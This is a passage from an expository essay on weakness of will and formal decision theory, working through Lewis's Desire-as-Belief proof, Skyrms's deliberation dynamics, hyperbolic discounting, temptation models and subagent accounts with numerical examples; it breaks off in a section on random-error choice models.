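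Wedgwood can't see how Hausman's total evaluations differ from judgments about what is better. Hausman says that total evaluations motivate people, but many philosophers think that value judgments do too. If the two are the same, then preferring sleep is judging it better, and utilities measure that judgment.

### Utility as judged goodness

On this third reading, the film-watcher judges sleep to be worth 10 and the film 8, but watches the film. They don't maximise utility, so they aren't fully rational if rational agents always maximise it.

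On this reading, an agent's preference between two options depends on the expected goodness of each. Wedgwood shows that it doesn't simply follow their belief about which is probably better. Suppose someone is 51 per cent sure that a first medicine is better than a second, but only by 1 point, and 49 per cent sure that the second is better by 100 points. They think the first is probably better, but the expected advantage of the second is 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49 points, so it would be rational to take the second.

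Wedgwood concludes that preference and utility are no longer needed, because a theory of rational choice can be stated directly in terms of maximizing expected goodness. This may not follow, because people can be cautious about goodness as well as money. An even chance of sleep or the dull film has an expected goodness of 8.5, half a point more than the good film, but someone might still prefer to have the good film for certain. Their preferences could satisfy all four axioms, but the utilities representing them would no longer match the amounts of goodness. On a scale where sleep has a utility of 10 and the dull film 7, the good film would need a utility above 8.5. Utilities would then measure how the agent ranks risky options, which depends partly on how good the agent thinks each outcome is.

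A defender of the film-watcher could redescribe the options. Perhaps staying up also brings the relief of not having to get off the sofa, and with that included the film scores 11. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that almost any apparently irrational preference can be made to fit the theory in this way. Some philosophers respond by limiting what may count as a relevant difference between outcomes, while others accept that the theory is a way of organising a person's attitudes and not a test they could fail. On the third reading, however, redescription can't help an agent who is really akratic. Such an agent judges sleep better all things considered, including the comfort of the sofa. If the film scored 11 in that judgment, the agent would judge it better and wouldn't be akratic.

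### Could desire be a kind of belief?

The last two readings treat wanting something and judging it good as different states that can differ in strength. If wanting something were the same as believing it good, they could not differ in this way. Davidson's second principle, that people who judge one thing better than another also want it more, might then be easy to defend.

David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1999, a reprint of a 1988 paper), defends the view, associated with David Hume, that only desires move people. He begins with a case in which a belief seems to move you to act against your desire. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, and is friendly and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that this would be best, all things considered. Lewis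 thinks that you also have a desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", without the enthusiasm of your "warm" desire for Neiss's company, but cold desires can move people too.

Lewis then tests one version of the opposing view. He calls it the Desire-as-Belief Thesis. It holds that a rational agent desires something exactly to the degree that they believe it would be good. For any proposition $A$, let $\mathring{A}$ (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that $A$ would be good. In symbols, the thesis is

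$$V(A) = C(\mathring{A})$$

where $V(A)$ measures how much the agent desires that $A$ be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $C(\mathring{A})$ is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that $A$ would be good. If someone is 60 per cent sure that a full night's sleep would be good, their desire for one should be 0.6.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe Lewis's first refutation as a sophisticated piece of algebra. In 1996, he published a simpler one, which *Desire, Expectation and Invariance (2015)* sets out in roughly these steps:

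1. Suppose the thesis is true of a rational agent, whatever the agent learns. When the agent learns something, they conditionalise, which means that their new credence in any proposition is their old credence in it *given* what they have learned.
2. Suppose also that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable $A$ is. This assumption is called Invariance.
3. If the agent learns $A$, their credence in $\mathring{A}$ becomes $C(\mathring{A} \mid A)$. By the thesis, this is also their new desire for $A$. By Invariance, it must equal their old desire, $C(\mathring{A})$.
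4. So $C(\mathring{A}) = C(\mathring{A} \mid A)$. In other words, finding out that $A$ is true must never affect how likely the agent thinks it is that $A$ would be good.
5. But an agent who meets this condition can stop meeting it just by learning something else.

For example, let $A$ be "I will get a full night's sleep" and $\mathring{A}$ "it would be good if I got a full night's sleep". The agent then learns from a reliable source that at least one of these is true:

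| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ are both true | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Only $A$ is true | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Only $\mathring{A}$ is true | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Neither is true | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Credence in $\mathring{A}$** | **0.6** | **0.75** |
| **Credence in $\mathring{A}$ given $A$** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

The news rules out the last case, and the agent divides the other three credences by 0.8 so that they add up to 1. Their credence that sleep would be good rises to 0.75, but their credence that it would be good given that they get it stays at 0.6. By the thesis, the agent should now desire sleep to degree 0.75. If they then learned that they would get it, the desire should fall to 0.6 by the thesis but stay at 0.75 by Invariance.

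The same thing can happen whenever the agent is less than certain about both propositions. The thesis, conditionalising and Invariance therefore can't all hold, except in trivial cases. Lewis gives up the thesis. Hájek and Pettit add that making desire and belief only nearly equal, or proportional, doesn't help, because the two sides of the equation can come to differ widely. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), by Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi, reaches a similar negative result.

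### Replies to Lewis

In *Defending desire-as-belief*, Huw Price (1989) replies by changing the equation. On his version, the desire for $A$ should match the agent's credence that $A$ would be good *given that it happens*, so that $V(A) = C(\mathring{A} \mid A)$. In the example, this credence is 0.6 before and after the news, and it would still be 0.6 if the agent learned that they would sleep well. This is also a natural way to think about desire, because how much someone wants a full night's sleep should depend on what getting it would be like.

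*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues against Invariance instead. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which desirability is usually understood as how welcome a piece of news would be. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to learn that they will. As a good thing becomes more certain, its news value falls towards zero, so learning that $A$ is true changes how desirable $A$ is. This is a fair objection to the proof, though perhaps not a deep one. As the paper explains, Invariance fails because of where Jeffrey puts the zero on his scale, and the agent's ranking of the possibilities need not change.

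The same paper argues that the thesis is false anyway, because being more confident that something is good isn't the same as thinking it *better*. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are 95 per cent sure that it would be good if Ann were saved, so according to the thesis, you desire this to degree 0.95. You think both being saved would be about twice as desirable, but on the thesis your desire for that can't exceed 1, because no credence can.

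John Broome's proposal avoids this difficulty. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person desires things to the degree of their expected goodness. If $g$ stands for the possible degrees of goodness, then

$$V(A) = \sum_g g \times C(A \text{ is good to degree } g)$$

On the thesis that we should desire things to the degree we expect them to be good, someone who gives equal credence to a night's sleep being good to degree 6 and to degree 10 should desire it to degree 8. Saving both friends can then be twice as desirable as saving one. Broome shows that this thesis is consistent with decision theory and thinks that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept it. Hume's followers can say that rationality requires certain desires to accompany certain beliefs without saying that the desires and beliefs are the same states.

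Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's results but point out that Lewis treats $\mathring{A}$ as one fixed proposition. On some ethical theories, what "good" or "right" refers to depends on the speaker's state of mind. If "sleep would be good" means "I approve of sleep", it is about whoever says it. Similarly, if the right act is the one with the most expected goodness by the agent's own estimate, then what makes an act right changes when the agent's credences change. $\mathring{A}$ could then become a different proposition after the agent learns something, and the equation might still hold.

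Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any desire, the agent will believe some proposition to the same degree, but that proposition need not be about what is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the theories they have in mind weren't invented to escape Lewis's proof. On these theories, however, if you say that sleep is good and I say that it isn't, each of us may only be reporting our own attitude, and it is hard to see what we disagree about. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

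### Judging better and wanting more

Lewis's theorem doesn't settle whether akrasia is possible. The thesis he refutes is about rational agents. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that experience of akrasia and confused desires would be enough to refute it as a claim about ordinary people, without a proof. Even if the thesis were true, it would not show that akratic action is impossible. It links desire to belief, and an agent whose desires matched their beliefs perfectly might still fail to act on them.

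The theorem also has less to do with better judgment than it seems to. Better judgment compares two options, while the thesis ties a rational agent's desire for each option only to her confidence that it would be good. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that going to bed would be good and 99 per cent sure that watching the film would be. Going to bed has goodness 10 if it is good, the film has goodness 8 if it is good, and otherwise each is worth nothing. The expected goodness of going to bed is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and that of the film is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, so the agent judges it better to go to bed. But by the thesis, a rational agent would want the film more, 0.99 to 0.95. The thesis therefore conflicts with Davidson's principle that people want more what they judge better, so Lewis's refutation of the thesis doesn't count against that principle.

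Broome's thesis fits the principle much better, because the agent's desires would then be 9.5 for going to bed and 7.92 for the film. If the thesis is correct about rational desire, someone who judges sleep better but wants the film more is irrational even before choosing. Someone who wants sleep more, in this sense, and still watches the film has rational desires but doesn't act on them.

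## Does maximising utility describe how agents deliberate?

A walker may take an umbrella out of habit, without giving a thought to the probability of rain. The choice can still have the highest expected utility, and the walker's preferences can still satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility can mean at least three things:

- **Criterion:** a choice is rational only if no other available option has a higher expected utility.
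- **Representation:** some set of utilities and probabilities fits the agent's preferences or choices.
- **Procedure:** agents decide by estimating utilities and probabilities, doing the calculation and taking the option with the highest result.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents maximising expected utility as a criterion for what agents ought to choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. Someone can accept both and still deny that people deliberate by calculating expected utilities.

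Calculating expected utility has an obvious weakness as a procedure, because the result depends on which considerations the agent has thought of. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui 2013), first presented in 1989, illustrates this with a choice of rental car. Loui sees a 40 per cent chance that his department will pay for an Alfa. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, and an economy car is worth 2, so he should take the Alfa. Then he remembers that his department chairman won't like it. The values fall to 8 and −4, which lowers the expected utility to 0.8, so he should take the economy car instead.

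Loui concludes that each calculation is only an argument for a choice, and that a fuller calculation can defeat it. Anyone who deliberates this way also has to decide when to stop adding considerations. Calculating the best time to stop would raise the same problem, so Loui says that at some level "one has to take one's chances".

### Where the conflict goes

Schwarz notes that people usually prefer one thing to another because of properties they care about, such as the taste of coffee or the caffeine in it. Multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of applied decision analysis, treats each option as a list of such properties and assigns a utility to the whole list. In the late-night choice, for example, the scores for rest and enjoyment add up to 10 for sleep and 8 for the good film.

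Once the agent has the totals, they only have to compare them. The 8 already includes the film's appeal. But people who are torn between sleep and a film don't usually have the totals yet, and most of their deliberation is working out how much each consideration matters. Expected-utility theory is little help with this. Dietrich and List (2013) point out in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* that the standard theory takes preferences between fully described outcomes as fixed. In the theory, new information can change an agent's preferences between uncertain prospects, but reflecting on what matters can't change their preferences between the outcomes themselves.

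Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, connect this with the difference between an observer's point of view and that of the person choosing. An observer can represent the choice in terms of the person's beliefs and preferences, whereas the person justifies it by giving reasons. Someone who went to bed, for example, will mention an early start rather than a utility of 10.

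A defender can reply that the theory was meant to apply only after the weighing is done. That is a reasonable limit for a criterion or a representation, but it means that an agent could satisfy the theory perfectly and still have weighed things badly, as Emily did when she thought it best to stay in her chemistry programme.

### Searle's gap

In *Rationality in Action* (2001), the philosopher John Searle attacks what he calls the Classical Model of Rationality. In a review of the book, Tuomela (2002) lists six assumptions in the model, including that beliefs and desires cause rational actions, that weakness of will occurs only if something is wrong with the psychological states leading to the action, and that an agent's basic desires must be consistent. Searle rejects all six. He thinks conflicting desires are normal, and that the task of rationality is to decide between them.

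Searle's main argument starts from the experience of making a decision. According to the course notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, he thinks people deciding how to vote must assume their beliefs and desires haven't already determined what they will do. He voted for Bill Clinton because they had attended the same Oxford college, but that reason didn't make him do it. As he puts it, "all effective reasons are made effective by the agent".

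The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Searle's later book *Freedom and Neurobiology* quotes his description of three such gaps: between the reasons and the decision, between the decision and the start of the action, and between starting a long action and finishing it. Someone who judges sleep better might decide on the film anyway, or decide on sleep and not get up, or get as far as the stairs and turn back. If every decision has these gaps, weakness of will is always possible and needs no special explanation, because the causes leading up to an action never guarantee it.

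Tuomela suspects that the Classical Model is a straw man, since current theories of action give intentions a central role alongside beliefs and desires. He also thinks that a motivational state can be sufficient in a particular case without being sufficient in general. When someone opens a window to air a room, their beliefs, desires and intention may together have been enough to cause the action. Akrasia shows that the same kind of state doesn't always lead to the same kind of action, which is a weaker conclusion than Searle's. The course notes add that even if the gap is psychologically real, it may correspond to nothing in the brain.

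The gap is a problem for expected-utility theory only if the theory treats utilities as causes that guarantee a choice. An agent who ranks sleep first but decides to watch the film has failed to meet the criterion, and Searle's account allows for that failure. But like Scotus's account, it doesn't explain why this agent decided to watch the film when another with the same reasons would have gone to bed.

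### Intentions that stay settled

Michael Bratman, who invented Sam and his bottle of wine, makes a different criticism, that intentions do something beliefs and desires can't. Rao and Georgeff summarise his view in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013, first presented in 1991). On this view, an intention is a plan that the agent is committed to. It creates new problems to solve, rules out options that conflict with it, and resists reconsideration, though not completely.

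Suppose Julie has decided to spend her week in Paris. She now has to find a hotel, and she needn't think about an invitation to dinner in Peoria that week. She has also settled where to go. If she only preferred Paris, by 10 to 9, that preference wouldn't stop her from weighing the two cities again every morning, which people with limited time can't keep doing.

One could try to explain this by including the time and effort of thinking in the utilities. Reconsidering Paris would take up an evening and probably wouldn't change Julie's mind, so leaving the question closed has the higher expected utility. This explains well why making plans is useful. But if Julie had to work this out each morning, she would lose the time that the plan was meant to save. Bratman's criticism therefore succeeds against maximising expected utility as a procedure for deliberating, but it can still be the criterion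 for whether a choice is rational.

Rao and Georgeff build intentions into a formal model. Their example is Phil, a politician who is certain to keep his seat in the House of Representatives if he stands for it again. That is worth 200 to him. Winning a seat in the Senate would be worth 300, and losing the Senate race 100. If his chance of winning is $p$, he should stand for the Senate when

$$300p + 100(1-p) > 200$$

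which is true when $p$ is more than one half. He can also hold an opinion poll before he decides. If the poll costs nothing, and a good result would put his chance above one half and a bad result below it, his best plan is to hold the poll and follow it.

A decision tree shows the choices, chance events and payoffs facing Phil, a politician. Rao and Georgeff convert the tree into a set of possible worlds, each with branching futures, and then prune the branches in stages. Phil believes he could retire from politics, but retiring is not among his goals, so they remove that branch. His intentions are the best of the remaining branches.

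In this model, an intention is a separate state from a belief or a goal, as Bratman wanted. But Phil intends only what he ranks highest, so the model cannot represent Sam, who intends to drink while thinking it best to abstain. The calculation also doesn't determine when Phil should reconsider, although Rao and Georgeff regard the balance between commitment and reconsideration as essential.

### Predicting one's own choice

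In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Isaac Levi objects to some versions of expected-utility theory, arguing that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to their own options while deciding what to do.

Suppose someone choosing between sleep and the good film can also buy a bet for 4 units of utility that pays 5 if they go to bed and nothing if they don't. They now have four options:

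| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Sleep** | 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 | 10 |
| **Good film** | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 |

At any price below 5, the best option is to take the bet and go to bed. If the most that people will pay for a bet shows how confident they are of winning it, this person is certain of going to bed. But Levi thinks people can deliberate only about options they regard as serious possibilities, and someone who is certain of going to bed doesn't regard the film as one. Going to bed is then the best option because it is the only one left. If this happened in every decision, a theory of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that deliberating agents should assign probabilities to their own options. He accepts that they could do so without contradicting themselves, as long as the probabilities play no part in evaluating bets or options.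 But the probabilities would then be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effect on the decision.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, objected to an earlier version of the argument on the grounds that an agent who has any doubt about going to bed may be wary of a bet that depends on it. For example, someone who has judged sleep better on each of the last ten nights, but has gone to bed on only one of them, might put their chance of going to bed tonight at 10 per cent. A bet that pays 5 if they go to bed is then worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to them, far less than its price of 4.

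Levi answers that if "take the bet and go to bed" is really an option, the agent must be sure that choosing it will bring it about. Someone who doubts this is predicting their behaviour rather than deliberating about it. He doesn't object to predicting later choices, as the Philippine savers did when they locked up their money. But the person who usually stays up seems to be doing both at once. They think they could go to bed and are trying to decide whether to, but know from experience that they probably won't. Levi can exclude this case only by insisting that the person doesn't fully regard going to bed as under their control, which is close to Watson's doubtful claim that akratic agents can't resist. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the other arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests several uses for these probabilities.

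Levi thinks the thesis rules out Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which gives a probability to every proposition, including propositions about what the agent will do. He also rejects causal decision theory wherever it conflicts with its rivals. If the thesis is right, Amelia, who is 80 per cent sure which envelope she will take, does not face a proper decision problem. Versions of expected-utility theory that use only the probabilities of outcomes given each act would be unaffected.

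Levi also uses the thesis to argue that people may reach the moment of choice with their values still in conflict and no complete ranking of their options. Peter Hammond had argued that rational agents need such a ranking. His argument treats a plan for several choices as if it were a single option, and Levi thinks that agents can't treat their own later choices in this way.

### Deliberation as a change in probabilities

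Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, from his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, consists of the very probabilities that Levi rejects. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, explains how it works. An undecided agent is in a "state of indecision", which gives each act a probability. The average of the acts' utilities, weighted by these probabilities, is the "status quo". An act that is better than the status quo has a "covetability" equal to the difference, and any other act has a covetability of zero. The agent then updates the probability of each act $A_i$ by the rule

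$$p_i' = \frac{k\,p_i + \text{cov}(A_i)}{k + \sum_j \text{cov}(A_j)}$$

where $k$ measures caution. The larger it is, the more slowly the agent moves.

Suppose the agent starts evenly divided between sleep and the good film, and $k$ is 1. The status quo is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, so sleep has a covetability of 1 and the film has none. The new probability of sleep is (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75. Repeating the calculation gives:

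| Round | Probability of sleep | Status quo | Covetability of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 9.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 9.80 | 0.20 |

The probability approaches 1 without reaching it, so computer versions of the model stop when the result is good enough. Here the process achieves nothing, because the utilities never change and the agent could have picked sleep at once.

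The model becomes useful when deliberating gives the agent new information. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, discusses a man who knows that Death will come for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has chosen the city by reliably predicting where the man will be. As the man inclines towards Aleppo, he gets evidence that Death will be there, which makes Damascus look better. Inclining towards Damascus makes Aleppo look better for the same reason.

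Suppose Death's predictions are perfect, and surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the man is 80 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo has an expected utility of 2 and Damascus 8. With $k$ at 10, the probability of Aleppo falls from 0.80 to 0.54 and then to 0.52, approaching one half. At one half, he regards the cities as equally good and has to pick one. With $k$ at 1, he overreacts, and the probability jumps from 0.80 to 0.14 and back up to 0.88. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008) advises users to raise $k$ if the process doesn't settle.

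This is a good answer to Levi's charge that such probabilities are useless. Armendt says a rational choice should take account of everything relevant that the agent believes at the time, and the man's leaning towards Aleppo is relevant to where Death will be. Skyrms and Levi do agree that a person who is absolutely sure what they will do has no need to deliberate.

In Skyrms's model, too, deliberation takes time and can change direction. But the model starts from utilities that already combine the agent's desires, so it doesn't show how someone weighs rest against enjoyment. It also excludes Searle's gap, because its updating rule "seeks the good", raising the probability of an act only if the act is better than the status quo. An agent who follows this rule can never move from indecision towards the film while ranking sleep higher.

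### Preferences built from reasons

Dietrich and List start with the reasons behind an agent's preferences. In their theory, a motivating reason is a proposition that can affect how the agent ranks the options it is true of. They make two main assumptions. First, if the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the agent is indifferent between them. Second, if new reasons begin to motivate the agent but are true of neither option, the agent's preference between the two stays the same. They prove that an agent meets these conditions exactly when a single "weighing relation" between combinations of reasons accounts for all the agent's preferences, whichever reasons are motivating at the time.

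In one of their examples, a person has two possible reasons for preferring a health care system, that it is available to everyone and that it is cheap for that person. Suppose availability has a weight of 2 and cheapness a weight of 1. If both reasons motivate the person, they prefer expensive care for everyone to cheap care that not everyone can get, by 2 to 1. If only cheapness motivates them, they prefer the cheap care, by 1 to 0. Their preference can reverse in this way without their learning anything new about either system.

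Reasons don't always have fixed weights like these. Dietrich and List describe a buyer choosing between three cars, each of which has two of three features: speed, size and being good for the environment. When only speed and size motivate the buyer, speed counts for more. When only size and the environment do, size counts for more, and when only the environment and speed do, the environment counts for more. No set of numerical weights could produce this pattern, yet the buyer ranks the three cars consistently whichever reasons are motivating. When all three are, the buyer is indifferent between the cars.

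The theory therefore accounts for much of what the utility totals left out. Deliberation can change which reasons motivate someone, for example by drawing attention to something they had overlooked, and so change their preferences. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) also allows the context of a choice to affect which properties of the options matter to the agent.

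This suggests an explanation of the late-night choice. Suppose "I'll be rested tomorrow" is true only of sleep and has a weight of 5, while "this will be fun" is true only of the good film and has a weight of 3. An agent motivated by both reasons prefers sleep. If the opening scene absorbs them so much that being rested tomorrow no longer motivates them, they prefer the film by 3 to 0. If their judgment changes along with their preference, this is Levy's judgment shift, not akrasia.

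Akrasia requires the agent's judgment about what is better to stay the same. Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones, which determine what a person *ought* to prefer. An akratic agent could believe that both reasons count and that they ought to prefer sleep, while only the fun of the film motivates them. But that belief plays no part in the formal theory unless it changes what motivates the agent, so the theory can describe the preference for the film without describing the judgment against it.

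Cailloux and Meinard model the judgment by recording which arguments a person thinks defeat which others. They allow the answers to vary with mood or with the other arguments the person has in mind. A "deliberated judgment" is roughly what the person would accept after considering all the relevant arguments and counter-arguments. If the agent thinks the early start defeats the case for the film whatever their mood, the judgment that sleep is better is stable, as the judgment of Tenenbaum's lawyer seemed to be. If they think this only on some evenings, they may not be acting against a settled judgment when they watch the film.

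## Which formal models let an agent choose against its own ranking?

In Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent who ranks sleep above the film can never drift towards the film. Real people do, and they also pay for gym memberships they never use. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have tried to model this behaviour by letting an agent's ranking change over time, giving the agent more than one ranking at once, or adding random errors to its choices.

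### A ranking that changes over time

Most people would rather have a reward sooner than later. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ days away has a present value of

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1 per day. A reward of 10 now is worth 10, and a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth 15/2 = 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. Five days earlier, the same rewards were five and six days away. They were then worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 15/7 = 2.14, so the agent preferred to wait for the 15. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example with money. Someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

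Economists more often assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.6, the agent again takes 10 now over 15 tomorrow, because 15 tomorrow is worth only 9 now. Five days earlier, the two rewards were worth 0.78 and 0.70, so the agent ranked them the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces a reversal.

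The late-night choice can reverse too. Sleep gives 2 tonight and 8 tomorrow, while the good film gives 5 tonight and 3 tomorrow. With $k$ at 1, the values are:

| | Sleep | Good film |
|---|---|---|
| The evening before | 2/2 + 8/3 = 3.67 | 5/2 + 3/3 = 3.50 |
| On the night | 2 + 8/2 = 6.00 | 5 + 3/2 = 6.50 |

The agent plans to sleep but then watches the film. On the simplest reading, this is a change of mind and not akrasia, because the agent follows one ranking the evening before and another on the night. On Mele's account, 6 and 6.5 could instead be the strengths of the agent's desires, while the agent still judges sleep better. That would be akrasia, but the discounting formula would then contain only the ranking by desire and omit the agent's judgment.

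Skalse and Abate describe an agent who can pay 1 to join a gym, then exercise at a cost of 16, and then enjoy a benefit of 30. Each step takes one period, and $k$ is 1. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. What the agent does depends on how it plans:

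- A **naive** agent doesn't expect its ranking to change, so it joins and then goes home.
- A **sophisticated** agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't join.
- A **resolute** agent keeps to its original plan, so it joins and exercises.

In this model, only the resolute agent acts against its current ranking, by exercising when it prefers not to. But that choice looks like strength of will. It resembles the self-torturer's decision to stop at setting 300 while preferring 301.

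The formula doesn't show that the earlier ranking is the right one. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks which values should govern a choice when a person's values change. Fernando wants to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. His later preference may be just as reasonable as his present one. It is easier to side with the earlier self in the late-night choice, because nothing has changed except how close the film is.

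### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that people control themselves through a kind of bargaining between their successive selves. Tonight's self wants to watch the film tonight but go to bed on later nights. It can't force later selves to go to bed, but it can treat tonight as a precedent. Suppose the agent faces the same choice on four nights in a row and expects to choose the same way each time. With $k$ still at 1, the values tonight are:

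| | Tonight | Tomorrow | Third night | Fourth night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 6.00 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 2.10 | 14.43 |
| Good film | 6.50 | 3.50 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 14.27 |

The agent now prefers to go to bed. Over only three nights, the film would still have the higher value, 12.42 to 12.33. On Ainslie's view, a lapse is harmful because it makes the agent expect more lapses. This gives people a motive to look for exceptions, such as birthdays, that don't set a precedent.

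Michael Bratman has objected that tonight's choice may be only a sign of what the agent will do later. If it has no effect on later choices, the agent has no reason to go to bed for their sake. Ainslie's theory is more convincing if a lapse damages the agent's confidence and so makes further lapses more likely. Either way, the agent takes whichever option ranks higher once the later nights are counted. The theory explains how people resist temptation, but an agent who watches the film when the bargaining fails ranks the film first.

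### Temptation as a second ranking

In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model in which agents care about what is on the menu as well as what they choose from it. Each option $x$ has two numbers. One, $u(x)$, measures how good it is apart from any temptation, and the other, $v(x)$, measures how tempting it is. The agent takes the option with the highest sum of the two, and a menu $M$ is worth

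$$W(M) = \max_{x \in M}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in M} v(y)$$

This equals the $u$ of the option the agent takes, minus the disutility of self-control, which is the gap in temptation between the most tempting option and the one taken.

Suppose a salad has a $u$ of 10 and a $v$ of 0, and a burger has a $u$ of 4. The value of each menu depends on how tempting the burger is:

| Menu | Burger's $v$ is 8 | Burger's $v$ is 5 |
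|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Burger only | 12 − 8 = 4 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Both | 12 − 8 = 4 (eats the burger) | 10 − 5 = 5 (eats the salad) |

If the burger's temptation is 8, the agent eats it, but would have given up as much as 6 units beforehand to take it off the menu. If its temptation is 5, the agent eats the salad, but resisting the burger leaves them 5 units worse off, so they would give up as much as 5 units beforehand to remove a burger they aren't going to eat. Without temptation, an extra option could never make a menu worse, because the agent could ignore it.

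This is closer to akrasia than hyperbolic discounting is, because the agent has both rankings at the same moment. If $u$ represents the agent's better judgment, the agent knowingly eats what they judge worse. But once the burger is on the menu, eating it is also the best they can do. Resisting a temptation of 8 subtracts 8 units, so eating the salad would leave them with 10 − 8 = 2, whereas eating the burger gives them 4. If they made a mistake, it was going to a restaurant that serves burgers. The model doesn't cover someone who judges the salad better even after counting the strain of resisting, and still eats the burger.

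These agents also never choose an option that is worse on one scale and no better on the other. If the dull film is no more tempting than the good one, they won't watch the dull one.

### Planners, doers and subagents

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model divides a person into a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, who each act for one period and care only about that period. In the late-night choice, tonight's doer gets 5 from the film and 2 from sleep, so it picks the film. The planner prefers sleep by 10 to 8 but can't act directly. It can only impose a rule that removes an option, or change how much the doer enjoys one, for example through guilt.

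If guilt takes 4 units off the film, the film is worth 1 to the doer and bed is worth 2, so the doer goes to bed. If guilt takes off only 2, the film is worth 3 and the doer still watches it. The film's value over the two days then falls from 8 to 6, so the guilt lowers the total without changing the choice.

It is hard to say who in this model is akratic. The planner judges sleep better but doesn't act, and the doer acts on its own preference. If the person is the planner, then something else has taken control, which sounds more like compulsion. If the person is the planner and the doer together, then the person does act against a judgment they hold, but the model explains this with two simpler agents, neither of which acts against its own judgment.

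Kaj Sotala's essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* divides the mind into many subagents. It draws on a theory of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain that helps select actions, in which different brain systems submit competing bids and the strongest one wins. In Sotala's example, someone checks their phone whenever they are bored, although they think letting their mind wander is more valuable. Suppose habit bids 8 for the phone and a planning system bids 6 for letting the mind wander, so the person checks the phone. If they vividly imagine the ideas they might have, another system might add 3 to the second bid, which would then win by 9 to 8.

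Sotala also quotes Marvin Minsky, who kept working when sleepy by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve the same problem. Minsky thought people need such tricks because direct control would be too dangerous. A species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. This would explain why Thaler and Shefrin's planner has to rely on guilt and rules.

Sotala concludes that akrasia is disagreement among subagents. On this view, a person keeps checking a phone because only some of their subagents favor stopping, and the system's overall judgment is to carry on. But if the overall judgment is whatever wins the bidding among subagents, nobody could act against it, just as nobody can act against a preference that we define by choice.

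The idea works better when the winning side has a plausible reason for its preference. Sotala describes Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe and now says yes to everything. Part of him still treats refusing as dangerous, which it may once have been. The phone habit, by contrast, may persist only because checking the phone was rewarding in the past, which hardly seems like a judgment.

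### Random error

A model with random error lets an agent choose even the dull film. The probability that the agent takes option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

where $U$ is utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent takes better options. For the three options in the late-night choice, the formula gives:

| $\beta$ | Sleep (10) | Good film (8) | Dull film (7) |
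|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |

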